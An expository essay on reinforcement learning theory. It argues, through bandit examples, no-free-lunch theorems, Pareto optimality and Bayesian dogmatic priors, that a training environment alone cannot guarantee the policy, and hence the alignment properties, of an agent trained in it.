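# Why an environment alone cannot fix the policy a learner ends up with

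## Learners, environments and what a guarantee would say

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings return an observation and a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm uses the record of these interactions to change how the system acts. The training environment consists of the surroundings and the rule that determines rewards.

Some companies now build such environments and sell them to AI laboratories. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe how these companies make working copies of spreadsheets, websites and code repositories, then attach tasks and automatic graders. A laboratory pays roughly four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use; otherwise the seller may offer the environment to several laboratories. Sellers often don't know how buyers use the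 environments. Some buyers run reinforcement learning in them, while others collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them.

Suppose a designer in this position publishes an environment and wants to promise that any agent trained in it, by anyone, will be honest, for example, or will never delete a user's files. Such a promise would be valuable because it would hold without anyone inspecting the buyer's training code. A 2025 forum post, *Making alignment a law of the universe*, expresses a similar hope. It proposes reshaping an AI system's training environment so that the behavior people want is also the behavior that works there. In a comment on the post, its author writes that "the environment's structure basically determines what the agent ends up being". The word "basically" leaves some room for the learning algorithm to affect the result, and whether the designer's promise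 holds depends on how large that effect is.

### Histories, environments, policies and values

The terms here come from general reinforcement learning, which makes very few assumptions about the agent's environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard definitions. At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A *history* is the finite sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far; it is empty before the first step.

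An *environment* e is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. It may never restart, and it may respond differently to the same action at different times. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions an environment that gives reward only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step. On this definition, the reward is part of the environment. People in the industry use the term more loosely, often calling the software surroundings the environment and the prompt with its grader the task.

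A *policy* π is a function that takes a history and returns a probability distribution over actions. It is defined for every possible history, including the many that will never occur.

The *value* of π in e after a history h is the expected discounted reward from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(π, e, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h]

The weight γₜ sets how much a reward at step t counts, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onward. Most authors use geometric weights, γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. Dividing by Γₜ gives a policy that collects 1/2 at every step a value of 1/2, whatever the weights. Without the division, as Cohen and colleagues point out, every value would shrink to 0 over time, and any statement about long-run values would be trivial. The optimal value after h is the highest value that any policy could achieve from h.

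This picture assumes that the agent and the environment are separate and interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards the environment returns. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well, but it fits a robot less well because the robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on. Under this model, the environment can shape a learner only through its responses to the learner's actions, and cannot change the learning algorithm directly.

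### Two uses of the word "policy"

A *learner* L is a learning algorithm, treated as a map from experience in an environment to a policy. L(e) is the policy that L ends with after training in environment e. L partly determines its own experience because it selects actions during training, so two learners in the same environment may gather quite different histories.

In the general theory, however, the word "policy" already covers the learning. It means the agent's complete rule for choosing actions from its first step onward. Leike remarks that he usually does not distinguish agent from policy, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, hold that there is no real distinction. A fixed rule can learn because its input, the history, keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues explain that a single function may behave one way on histories shorter than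 100 steps and another way on longer ones, and that its output may suit whatever the history has revealed about the environment.

Engineers usually mean something narrower. Training produces a set of network weights, which determine how the system responds to a given situation, and the engineers then use that system somewhere else. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix". Its examples include TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and did no learning during its matches, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

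*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formalizes the engineers' usage. The agent sorts histories into finitely many states in a fixed way, and a policy maps each state to a distribution over actions. A separate learning rule σ selects which policy to use based on the history so far. In this usage, a learner is σ plus a decision about when to stop.

The engineers' usage converts easily to the theorists'. If an agent acts after every history h as the policy σ(h) would act, it follows one rule over whole histories, and that rule includes the learning. The reverse conversion is not unique. Abel and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent as switching between simpler policies, and that infinitely many different sets of simpler policies will work. Where the learner stops and the policy begins is therefore partly a choice of description, even though the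 agent behaves the same way under every description.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks that keep improving at a new task after their weights have stopped changing, because they take their own history in that task as an input. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) calls a policy that depends on a long history an "algorithm". A network that adapts this way involves two learners, the algorithm that set the weights and the frozen network itself. Anyone stating a guarantee about what the first produced has to specify whether it also covers what the second may learn later.

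Under train-then-fix, "the policy L ends with" means the policy in the weights when training stops. A policy over whole histories has no such moment, so the phrase has to refer to long-run behavior. Abel and colleagues define an agent as settling if, from some history onward, it always acts exactly as one of the simpler policies would. Other agents never settle. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose makers collect new responses from users and update the model every one and a half to two hours. Such a system has no last policy, so a useful guarantee would have to hold for every policy after some date.

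### The promise with its quantifiers

The designer's promise, an environment-level guarantee, now has a definite form:

For every learner L in class C, the policy L(e) has property P.

Learners and environments often involve chance. L(e) then varies from run to run, and the guarantee needs a qualifier such as "with probability 1". The property P can be as strong as "is exactly this policy" or as weak as "never takes this one action". It can concern the policy's behavior in e or its behavior elsewhere after deployment. Behavior elsewhere is harder to guarantee because it depends on how the policy responds to histories that e may never produce.

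Most theorems about reinforcement learning fix a learner and make a claim about every environment in a large class. The optimality conditions that Cohen and colleagues study, for instance, require a single agent to do well in the long run in every environment with computable probabilities. Such theorems suit an engineer who has an algorithm but does not know where people will use it, whereas the designer here knows the environment but not the algorithm. A theorem of the usual kind still helps if it applies to every member of C, since the designer can then work out what it implies for e. The designer can also choose e, which the usual theorem does not allow, and may pick an odd environment precisely because many learners behave alike in it.

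The strength of a guarantee depends on C, the class of learners it covers. If C contains a single algorithm with all its settings fixed, the guarantee is an ordinary prediction that anyone can test by running the algorithm. If C contains every learner, it includes one that ignores its experience and returns a policy chosen in advance, so the guarantee holds only if every possible policy has property P. Between these extremes, adding learners to C can make a true guarantee false but cannot make a false one true.

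If C is defined as the class of learners that end up with property P in e, the guarantee is true by definition and useless. A useful C needs a description that a buyer could check without first training in e and looking at the result. For example, C could be the learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, or those whose losses stay below some bound in all environments of a given kind. C also has to include the methods that buyers use, which according to Barber and Denain are at least reinforcement learning and imitation of successful attempts. Imitation can use a single good attempt, but common reinforcement learning methods for language models compare several attempts at the same task and get no signal when every attempt earns the same score.

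### Two arms and three learners

A two-armed *bandit*, named after the slot machine, illustrates the problem. In a bandit, the agent observes only its rewards, and each reward depends only on the arm it has just pulled. Here, the safe arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The unknown arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the learner isn't told which. In the actual environment it gives 1, so the best policy is to pull the unknown arm forever, for a value of 1.

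While a learner pulls only the safe arm, it receives a reward of 1/2 each time, and it would receive the same rewards if the unknown arm paid 0. Pulling the unknown arm once is enough to learn what it pays.

Consider three learners.

The always-safe learner pulls the safe arm at every step. After a thousand steps it has a thousand rewards of 1/2 and no information about the other arm.

The try-each-once learner pulls the safe arm, then the unknown arm, and then keeps pulling whichever gave the higher reward. Its first two rewards are 1/2 and 1, so it pulls the unknown arm from the third step on. It loses very little reward by trying both arms. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, its value from the first step is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95.

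The random learner tosses a fair coin at every step to choose an arm, and averages 3/4 per step. The chance that it has not tried the unknown arm after ten steps is 1 in 1,024, so it almost certainly has the same decisive evidence as the try-each-once learner, but it never uses that evidence.

| Learner | Policy it ends with | Value of that policy | Value if the unknown arm had paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
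| Always-safe | Safe arm forever | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Try-each-once | Unknown arm forever | 1 | 1/2 (it would have kept the safe arm) |
| Random | A coin toss at every step | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The environment is the same in every row, but the final policies all differ. The guarantee "The trained agent pulls the unknown arm" is true if C contains only the try-each-once learner, and false if C also contains either of the others. "The trained agent averages at least 1/2 per step" is true for all three learners, but only because neither arm ever gives a reward below 1/2, so it would be true even without learning.

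Most people will want to exclude the random learner, and perhaps the always-safe learner too, because neither seems to be really learning. There is little case for keeping the random learner. The always-safe learner is harder to rule out, since an agent that reasoned carefully but was strongly suspicious of the unknown arm from the start could make exactly the same choices. To exclude it, the designer needs a condition on learners that it doesn't meet, and the usual candidates rely on three more terms.

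A *trap* is a situation with poor prospects that no later action can undo, as when a robot drives off a cliff. The two-armed example has no traps because both arms always remain available. *Regret* is how much less reward a learner has collected so far than the best fixed alternative in a stated comparison class would have. After 100 steps, measured against the better arm, the always-safe learner has a regret of 50 and the try-each-once learner has a regret of 1/2. *Inductive bias*, as Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980, is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another, apart from consistency with the examples it has seen. Gordon and desJardins quote and broaden this definition. If a learner has pulled only the safe arm, only its inductive bias can determine what it concludes about the unknown arm.

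## The argument that some learner outputs any policy you like

For any policy π, however odd, there is a learner that outputs π in every environment. It receives the record of its training but ignores it. We call this the constant learner for π. The always-safe learner in the two-armed example is a constant learner.

For every policy, there is a constant learner that outputs it regardless of training. A guarantee that all learners output policies with property P therefore holds if and only if every policy has P, so it doesn't depend on training.

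The constant learner for π outputs π in every environment, so an opponent can name π before the designer starts building the environment. No choice of rewards, tasks or training length will change the result.

### What survives, and why only "almost any" policy

Some guarantees do hold for every policy, because an environment limits what an agent can do. If the software has no command that deletes files, no agent will delete a file there, and in general no agent will reach a state that no sequence of actions leads to. These limits are the reason for running untrusted programs in a sandbox. But they also hold for an agent with no training, and they no longer apply once the agent moves to a computer that has a delete command.

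The claim is limited to "almost any" policy because real learners are computer programs. There are only countably many programs but uncountably many policies over histories of unlimited length, so most policies have no program that computes them. This matters little in practice, because a program can come as close as anyone likes to the value of any policy, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The program stores the policy's actions for the first k steps in a lookup table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. In every environment, its value then differs from the original policy's by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁, the share of the total weight that falls after step k. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, that share is 0.9ᵏ, so 44 steps bring the difference below 0.01.

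Even with only two possible observation-reward pairs at each step, the table needs about 17.6 trillion entries to cover 44 steps, so memory is a more serious limit than computability. Engineers use "policy" to mean a map from finitely many states to actions. In that sense, every deterministic policy is a finite table, and memory is the only limit.

### Learners that do use their data

The obvious objection is that a constant learner doesn't learn anything, and nobody would choose a learner that ignores its training environment. But *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses a body of theory that covers every function from data to conclusions, including a "learning-resistant" one with a constant output. Deciding which of these functions should count as inductive is an old philosophical problem.

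Even if the designer excludes constant learners, a slightly different learner causes nearly the same problem. During training, it finds and records the best action in each state it visits. Afterwards, it takes the recorded action in those states and does whatever π would do in all others. This learner uses its data and acts optimally in the states it has visited, but its behavior in new states is as arbitrary as a constant learner's. If there are 30 states with four actions each, and training visits 20 of them, then 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies match the recorded actions, and each is returned by some learner of this type.

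The environment now has some influence, because it determines what the agent does in the states the agent visited during training. A designer who could make training visit every state that will ever matter could guarantee how learners of this type behave. That is possible in a small game but much harder for an agent that will work on strangers' computers.

A learner has even more freedom when its policy depends on the whole history. Each step makes the history longer, so within a single run the learner never faces the same history twice. To use past experience, it has to treat each new history as similar to some earlier ones. Experience alone can't determine which similarities count, since any record of the past fits many patterns that lead to different predictions.

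### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and C. Schaffer proved results of this kind, called the *no-free-lunch theorems*, for supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of other inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose someone has tried five of the eight kinds and found none of them tasty. The other three kinds can be labeled in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, all of which fit the data perfectly.

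The table compares three rules for predicting the untried kinds. "Same again" predicts that none is tasty, "reversal" predicts that all are, and "mixed" predicts N, N, T. Each entry is the number of correct predictions out of three.

| True labels of the untried kinds | Same again (NNN) | Reversal (TTT) | Mixed (NNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNN | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| NTN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
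| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TTT | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every rule averages 1.5 correct guesses per case. Each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight cases and not tasty in the other four, so either guess about it is right four times. Three kinds therefore give 12 correct guesses over the eight cases. Analyzing the five known bowls at more length doesn't change this total, because the rule still ends with three guesses.

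Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the general version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and m possible labels, and every assignment of labels to inputs is equally probable. Then every algorithm, on any training data, has an expected error rate of 1 − 1/m on the inputs it has not seen, which is 1/2 for two labels and 9/10 for ten. This is because knowing the labels of some inputs leaves every label equally probable for each of the others.

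The five bowls leave eight completions open, and for each completion there is a rule that reaches it from those same five bowls. This follows from counting, nobody disputes it, and it is all the designer's problem needs. The further claim that all rules do equally well depends on giving the eight completions equal weight, which is disputed. Objections to equal weighting can give reasons to exclude some learners from the class C, but they can't establish a guarantee for all learners.

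### Whether some learners deserve to be left out

Lattimore and Hutter think the equal weighting is a mistake. They point out that if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform assumption about its color still makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. They propose giving more weight to simple assignments of labels. They base the weights on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about a million bits long.

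With this weighting, some algorithm does better than chance on average. Lattimore and Hutter call that result "extremely weak" and go on to study a learner that chooses the simplest assignment consistent with its training data. If it sees a small, well-spread fraction θ of n inputs, and the true assignment has Kolmogorov complexity K, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2K/(nθ), ignoring some constants. If K is 1,000 bits and the training data contain 1% of ten million inputs, this bound is about 2%. The learner is an ideal, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

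What a learner ends up with also depends heavily on which examples it gets. Lattimore and Hutter describe 16 inputs, the four-digit binary strings, where the correct label is the first digit. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest consistent rule is probably "always 0", and a learner that picks it gets the other eight strings wrong. If the training strings are chosen by coin toss, the learner will very likely find the right rule. So once the learner is fixed, whoever designs its training data has a lot of influence over what it learns.

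Two more recent papers make it more plausible that simplicity matters outside such idealized settings. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks are likewise biased toward simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that such a bias gives no advantage on average over all possible targets, but can let a learner do much better than chance if the targets are less than maximally complex.

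Wolpert reads his theorems more modestly than the slogan "all algorithms are equal" suggests. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and does not recommend believing in it. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it will face. He also proves that search algorithms still tie when their performance is averaged over all possible probability distributions instead of over all problems. Showing that the real world isn't uniform is therefore not enough to determine which algorithm to use. He replies to Lattimore and Hutter that they have simply assumed a distribution that favors short programs.

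Wolpert's favorite illustration involves cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms by testing each one on data held back from its training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the algorithm that does worst on those tests. By Wolpert's theorem, the two methods perform equally well on average over all possible targets. He admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and says that nobody has yet formalized the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

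Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Weighting all possibilities equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that every algorithm then does equally badly. Averaging over all distributions only repeats this assumption at a higher level. They still accept the weaker conclusion that every algorithm that takes only data performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well, which requires no weighting.

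They then point out that many standard methods take a second input, called a *model*, which is a set of candidate answers or a prior over them. One example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. With F candidates and n examples drawn independently from one distribution, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln F / 2n), which is about 0.02 for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. The opposite method picks the candidate with the most training errors, and its expected error is within the same bound of the worst candidate's. So there is a good reason to prefer one method to the other when a model is given, whatever the distribution of the data.

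This seems the best answer to the skeptical reading of the theorems, but it helps the environment designer less than it first appears to. Empirical risk minimization needs a model, and here the buyer supplies it. If that model contains a single candidate, the buyer gets that candidate back whatever the data are, which is the constant learner again. So the designer can't describe C only as "buyers who minimize training error" and has to specify something about their models too. Even if the buyers share a model, the bound only limits how often the chosen candidate is wrong, and two candidates with almost the same low error rate can still disagree about a particular file.

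Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the model also needs a justification, and in deep learning it is hard to separate the model from the method. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) defends a preference for simpler sets of candidates because they have better learning guarantees. But those guarantees are relative to the chosen set, which might contain no good answer, and he grants that the standard theory seems unable to explain why deep networks generalize as they do.

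### The weakest test of rationality

Perhaps the designer can exclude foolish learners without specifying a model, by requiring only *Pareto optimality*, a very mild condition. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. Here "policy" is used in the theorists' sense, which includes any learning. If a policy fails this test, another policy is sometimes better and never worse, so there seems to be no reason to keep it.

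The test does exclude the random learner in the two-armed example. Suppose the class contains only two environments, one where the unknown arm always gives 1 and one where it always gives 0, and keep γ = 0.9. The random learner has a value of 3/4 in the first and 1/4 in the second. A rival that pulls the unknown arm once and then keeps whichever arm is better does better in both, with values of 1 and 0.45. The always-safe learner, which has a value of 1/2 in both environments, passes because any policy that ever tries the unknown arm has a value below 1/2 where that arm gives 0.

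Marcus Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that an agent maximizing its expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments is Pareto optimal. It describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

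Their proof is short. It considers policies that choose a definite action after each history, and works by contradiction.

1. Suppose π is not Pareto optimal. Then it has a rival π′ whose value is at least as high in every computable environment and higher in at least one.
2. Since their values differ somewhere, there must be a history that both policies can reach and after which they act differently. Let h be the shortest such history, with k − 1 steps, and let a be the action that π takes after it. The rival takes some other action.
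3. Construct an environment μ as follows. For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the observations and rewards recorded in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is a, the reward is 1 from then on. If it is anything else, the reward is 0 from then on.
4. Run both policies in μ. They see the same observations and rewards and take the same actions until h is complete, so they have collected equal rewards. Then π takes a and gets 1 forever, while π′ gets 0 forever. The value of π is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁, which is γᵏ⁻¹ with geometric weights and therefore positive.
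5. A program for μ needs to store only the finite history h and the single action a. So μ is computable even if π is not, and it belongs to the class. But π′ has a lower value than π in μ, which contradicts step 1.

Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" of π. For every rival, a policy has a buddy environment in which it does better. The argument also covers policies that choose actions at random. If two such policies π and π′ behave differently, some sequence of actions is more likely under π than under π′, and an environment can reward exactly that sequence. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 forever if the first pull is of the safe arm, and 0 forever otherwise. The random learner has a value of 1/2 there, while the rival that beat it in the earlier example has a value of 0.

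So restricting C to learners that are Pareto optimal over all computable environments excludes none, not even the constant learners. Making the class of environments slightly smaller doesn't help, because μ needs only finitely many internal states. Leike makes the same point in his thesis. A much smaller class can make the test exclude some learners, as the two-armed example shows. But choosing that class means assuming that environments like μ don't matter, and this assumption serves the same purpose as a model. A buyer may reasonably make a different one. Hutter's agent also depends on such an assumption, expressed in its weights on environments, and Leike and Hutter show that strange enough weights can make such an agent follow almost any computable policy.

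### Any behavior fits any reward

A similar difficulty arises in inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, a function that maps reward functions to policies. The observer sees only the policy p(R). The paper proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, so without an assumption about how the agent plans, its behavior is compatible with any goals. The proof uses the "indifferent" planner, which maps every reward function to π. This planner is the constant learner with a reward function as its input instead of an environment.

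Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not help here. The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere is hardly more complex than the policy itself. A planner that minimizes its reward, paired with the reward function −R, fits exactly as well as a planner that maximizes its reward, paired with R, and takes only a few more bits to describe. They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, though they label this a conjecture. This claim is less secure because human motives can be complicated and still belong to the shortest description of human behavior. The problem with reversed signs does not depend on it.

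Restricting learners to simple ones fails in a similar way. A program for the constant learner needs only a description of π and an instruction to output it regardless of the data, so if π is simple, the learner is too. "Do nothing" and "always agree with the user" are very simple policies, and choosing the shortest possible training code could produce either.

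## Whether Bayesian updating is restriction enough

A constant learner ignores its data, so the designer might limit C to learners that use data as probability theory prescribes. A *Bayesian learner* starts with a list of possible environments and a prior, which gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν). After every step it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions, called the *mixture* and written ξ. It follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

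*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of Bayesian agents, says that Bayesian induction has no parameters except the list of environments and the prior. But buyers choose both, and the designer needs to know how much those choices still matter after long training.

### What the data are sure to teach

A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 supports an optimistic answer. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes two observers who start with different probabilities and watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose the second observer's probabilities are the true ones, and the first gives positive probability to every event that the second does. Then their forecasts merge with probability 1, meaning that the largest disagreement between them about any future event, however distant, shrinks to zero.

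A Bayesian learner meets this condition if the true environment e is on its list. The mixture gives every event at least w(e) times the probability that e gives it, so it can't rule out anything that might happen in e. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show that whatever policy π the learner follows, its forecasts of what π will lead to and its estimate of π's value converge to the truth, even if the environment isn't stable or repetitive.

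Bayesian convergence applies only to the actions the learner takes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an agent that becomes certain it will survive the actions it takes, but still believes that a different action might kill it. The agent never takes that action, so nothing it sees can confirm or correct the belief.

Correct predictions do not guarantee high rewards, but Marcus Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a condition under which a Bayesian learner achieves both. A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its value approaches the optimal value in each of them. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayesian learner's policy is too, whatever positive weights it initially gives the environments.

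The core of the proof compares the Bayesian learner with an arbitrary policy when rewards are added up over m steps without discounting. Let Δ be the expected reward that policy loses compared with the optimal policy for each environment, averaged over the environments by their prior weights. The Bayesian learner maximizes average reward under those weights, so its own average loss is at most Δ. The true environment e, with prior weight w(e), contributes w(e) times the learner's loss there to that average. Since the loss in every environment is at least zero, the learner's loss in e is at most Δ/w(e).

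Suppose the learner in the two-armed example gives probability 1/100 to the unknown arm paying 1. A policy that tries this arm first loses nothing if it pays 1 and loses 1/2 if it pays 0, so Δ is 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495. If the arm does pay 1, the Bayesian learner loses at most 49.5 in total, however large m is. Over 10,000 steps, that is less than 0.005 per step. The loss per step therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, even though the prior was strongly mistaken.

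### The pull that never comes

Geometric discounting changes the outcome. Let p be the learner's prior probability that the unknown arm pays 1. Pulling only the safe arm has a value of 1/2. If the learner tries the unknown arm, then with probability p it gets 1 from then on, for a value of 1. Otherwise it gets 0 once and goes back to the safe arm, for a value of γ/2. Trying the arm is worthwhile only if

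p + (1 − p)γ/2 > 1/2, which simplifies to p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

| Discount γ | Lowest p at which the learner is willing to try |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1/11, about 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 1/101, about 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1/1,001, about 0.001 |

Take γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05. Trying the unknown arm has an expected value of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, which is less than the safe arm's 0.5, so the learner pulls the safe arm. The safe arm pays 1/2 whatever the unknown arm would have paid, so p stays at 0.05 and the learner pulls the safe arm at every later step too. It predicts every reward correctly, as the convergence theorem implies, but if the unknown arm pays 1, it earns only half of what it could. It behaves exactly like the always-safe learner, although it has made no error in reasoning.

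Hutter's theorem does not rule this out, even though the try-each-once learner ends up with the better arm in both environments. For discounted rewards, the theorem applies only if good policies exist after the history that the Bayesian learner itself produces. Suppose a new policy takes over after a thousand safe pulls. Trying the unknown arm immediately loses 0.05 of value if that arm's reward is 0, while never trying it loses 0.5 if the reward is 1. Waiting before trying it reduces the first loss but increases the second. The losses are the same after a million safe pulls, so no policy can make both approach zero.

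*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes a more general point about learners that choose between a known arm and an unknown one using only their current beliefs. Once such a learner picks the known arm, it learns nothing new, so it picks that arm forever. The argument applies even if the learner's rule isn't optimal, as long as the rule doesn't choose at random.

A more open-minded prior doesn't fully solve the problem if rewards are noisy. Suppose the unknown arm pays 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and pays 0 otherwise. The learner starts with even odds and has γ = 0.9. Each 0 divides the odds that the arm is good by three, so after three in a row the probability that it is good is 1/28. Even if one more pull would reveal whether the arm is good, it would be worthwhile only if that probability were above 1/11. The learner therefore gives up on the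 arm after three 0s in a row at the start, if not sooner, and never returns. A good arm starts with three 0s 1 time in 64.

Economists call this *incomplete learning*. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treats a seller trying out prices as a gambler choosing between arms. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarizes Rothschild's result that a seller who chooses from finitely many prices and follows the optimal policy for discounted profits may never learn the true demand.

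Harrison and colleagues also give an example in which a seller can keep making sales and learn nothing. The chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x, and at a price of 1 both formulas give 1/2. If the seller gives probability 2/3 to the second formula and wants the highest expected revenue from the next customer, the best price is 1, so no sale or refusal changes the seller's beliefs. A seller who knew which formula was true would earn about 9% more under the first or 7% more under the second.

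These failures also occur when the prior is accurate. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a series of Bayesian agents who each choose the arm that currently looks best, in bandits whose average rewards are drawn from the agents' prior. For any set S of arms, the chance that nobody ever tries an arm in S is at least the expected difference between the best average reward outside S and the best inside it. If there are two arms, with expected average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries the second. These agents ignore the future value of information, so the result applies to a cruder learner than the optimal one that Rothschild studied.

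Discounting is essential to Rothschild's result. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, notes that later generalizations hold only with discounting, and that Kelly proved in 1981 that a standard optimal rule leads to complete learning without it.

### A prior for any policy

A designer could reply that a prior should come from a principle rather than be an arbitrary number such as 0.05. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, is the best-known attempt to supply such a prior. It is a Bayesian learner that considers every environment that a program can simulate or approximate in a suitable sense. It gives environment ν a weight of about 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of its shortest description. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with most of the total weight. The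 length of a description depends on the programming language, which the theory represents by a *universal machine*, a computer that can run the programs of any other.

Leike and Hutter call a prior *universal* if it gives positive weight to every environment on AIXI's list. They prove that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which the learner follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. They call this a *dogmatic prior* and build it from an ordinary universal mixture ξ.

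1. Define an environment ν that copies ξ as long as every action is the one π would take. After the first action that π would not take, ν pays 0 forever. Both ξ and π have programs of the required kind, so ν has one too and is on the list.
2. Form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment still has positive weight. After rescaling, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has a share of ε/(1 + ε).
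3. Suppose the learner has followed π so far. Its history has the same probability in ν as in ξ, so Bayes' rule changes both weights by the same factor, and rescaling cancels the change. The share of ν is still 1/(1 + ε), however long the history is.
4. Continuing with π has the same value in ν and ξ, and so also in ξ′. By assumption this value is above ε.
5. Any other action earns 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Its value in ξ′ is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε.
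6. So the action that π recommends is the only optimal one.

With ε = 0.01, the learner starts 99% sure that any deviation from π leads to a reward of 0 forever. Nothing it sees while following π can make it less sure, and deviating has an expected value of at most 0.0099.

In his thesis, Leike adapts the proof to lists of environments that do not contain their own mixture, by making a separate punishing copy of each environment. The proof therefore does not depend on AIXI's unusually long list. Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally, if the list is broad enough and its weights can be chosen freely.

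A dogmatic prior can hold the learner to a poor policy. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. The policy averages 1/3, which is enough for AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior to keep following it, while guessing at random would average 1/2. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can hold the learner to any arm with a positive average reward. A designer who knew π could make its reward in e almost zero, because the learner may deviate once it expects less than ε from following π. But the buyer could have chosen a smaller ε or a different π.

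The result is stronger for a learner with a finite lifetime, meaning one that gives no weight to rewards after some step m. There are only finitely many histories of up to m steps, so ε can be chosen smaller than π's value after every one of them. The learner then never deviates from π. For every policy, some universal prior therefore makes it the only optimal policy for the learner's whole lifetime. This holds even for an uncomputable policy, because a finite table can store its first m steps. With an unlimited lifetime and a computable π, the learner's value can be made arbitrarily close to π's in every environment.

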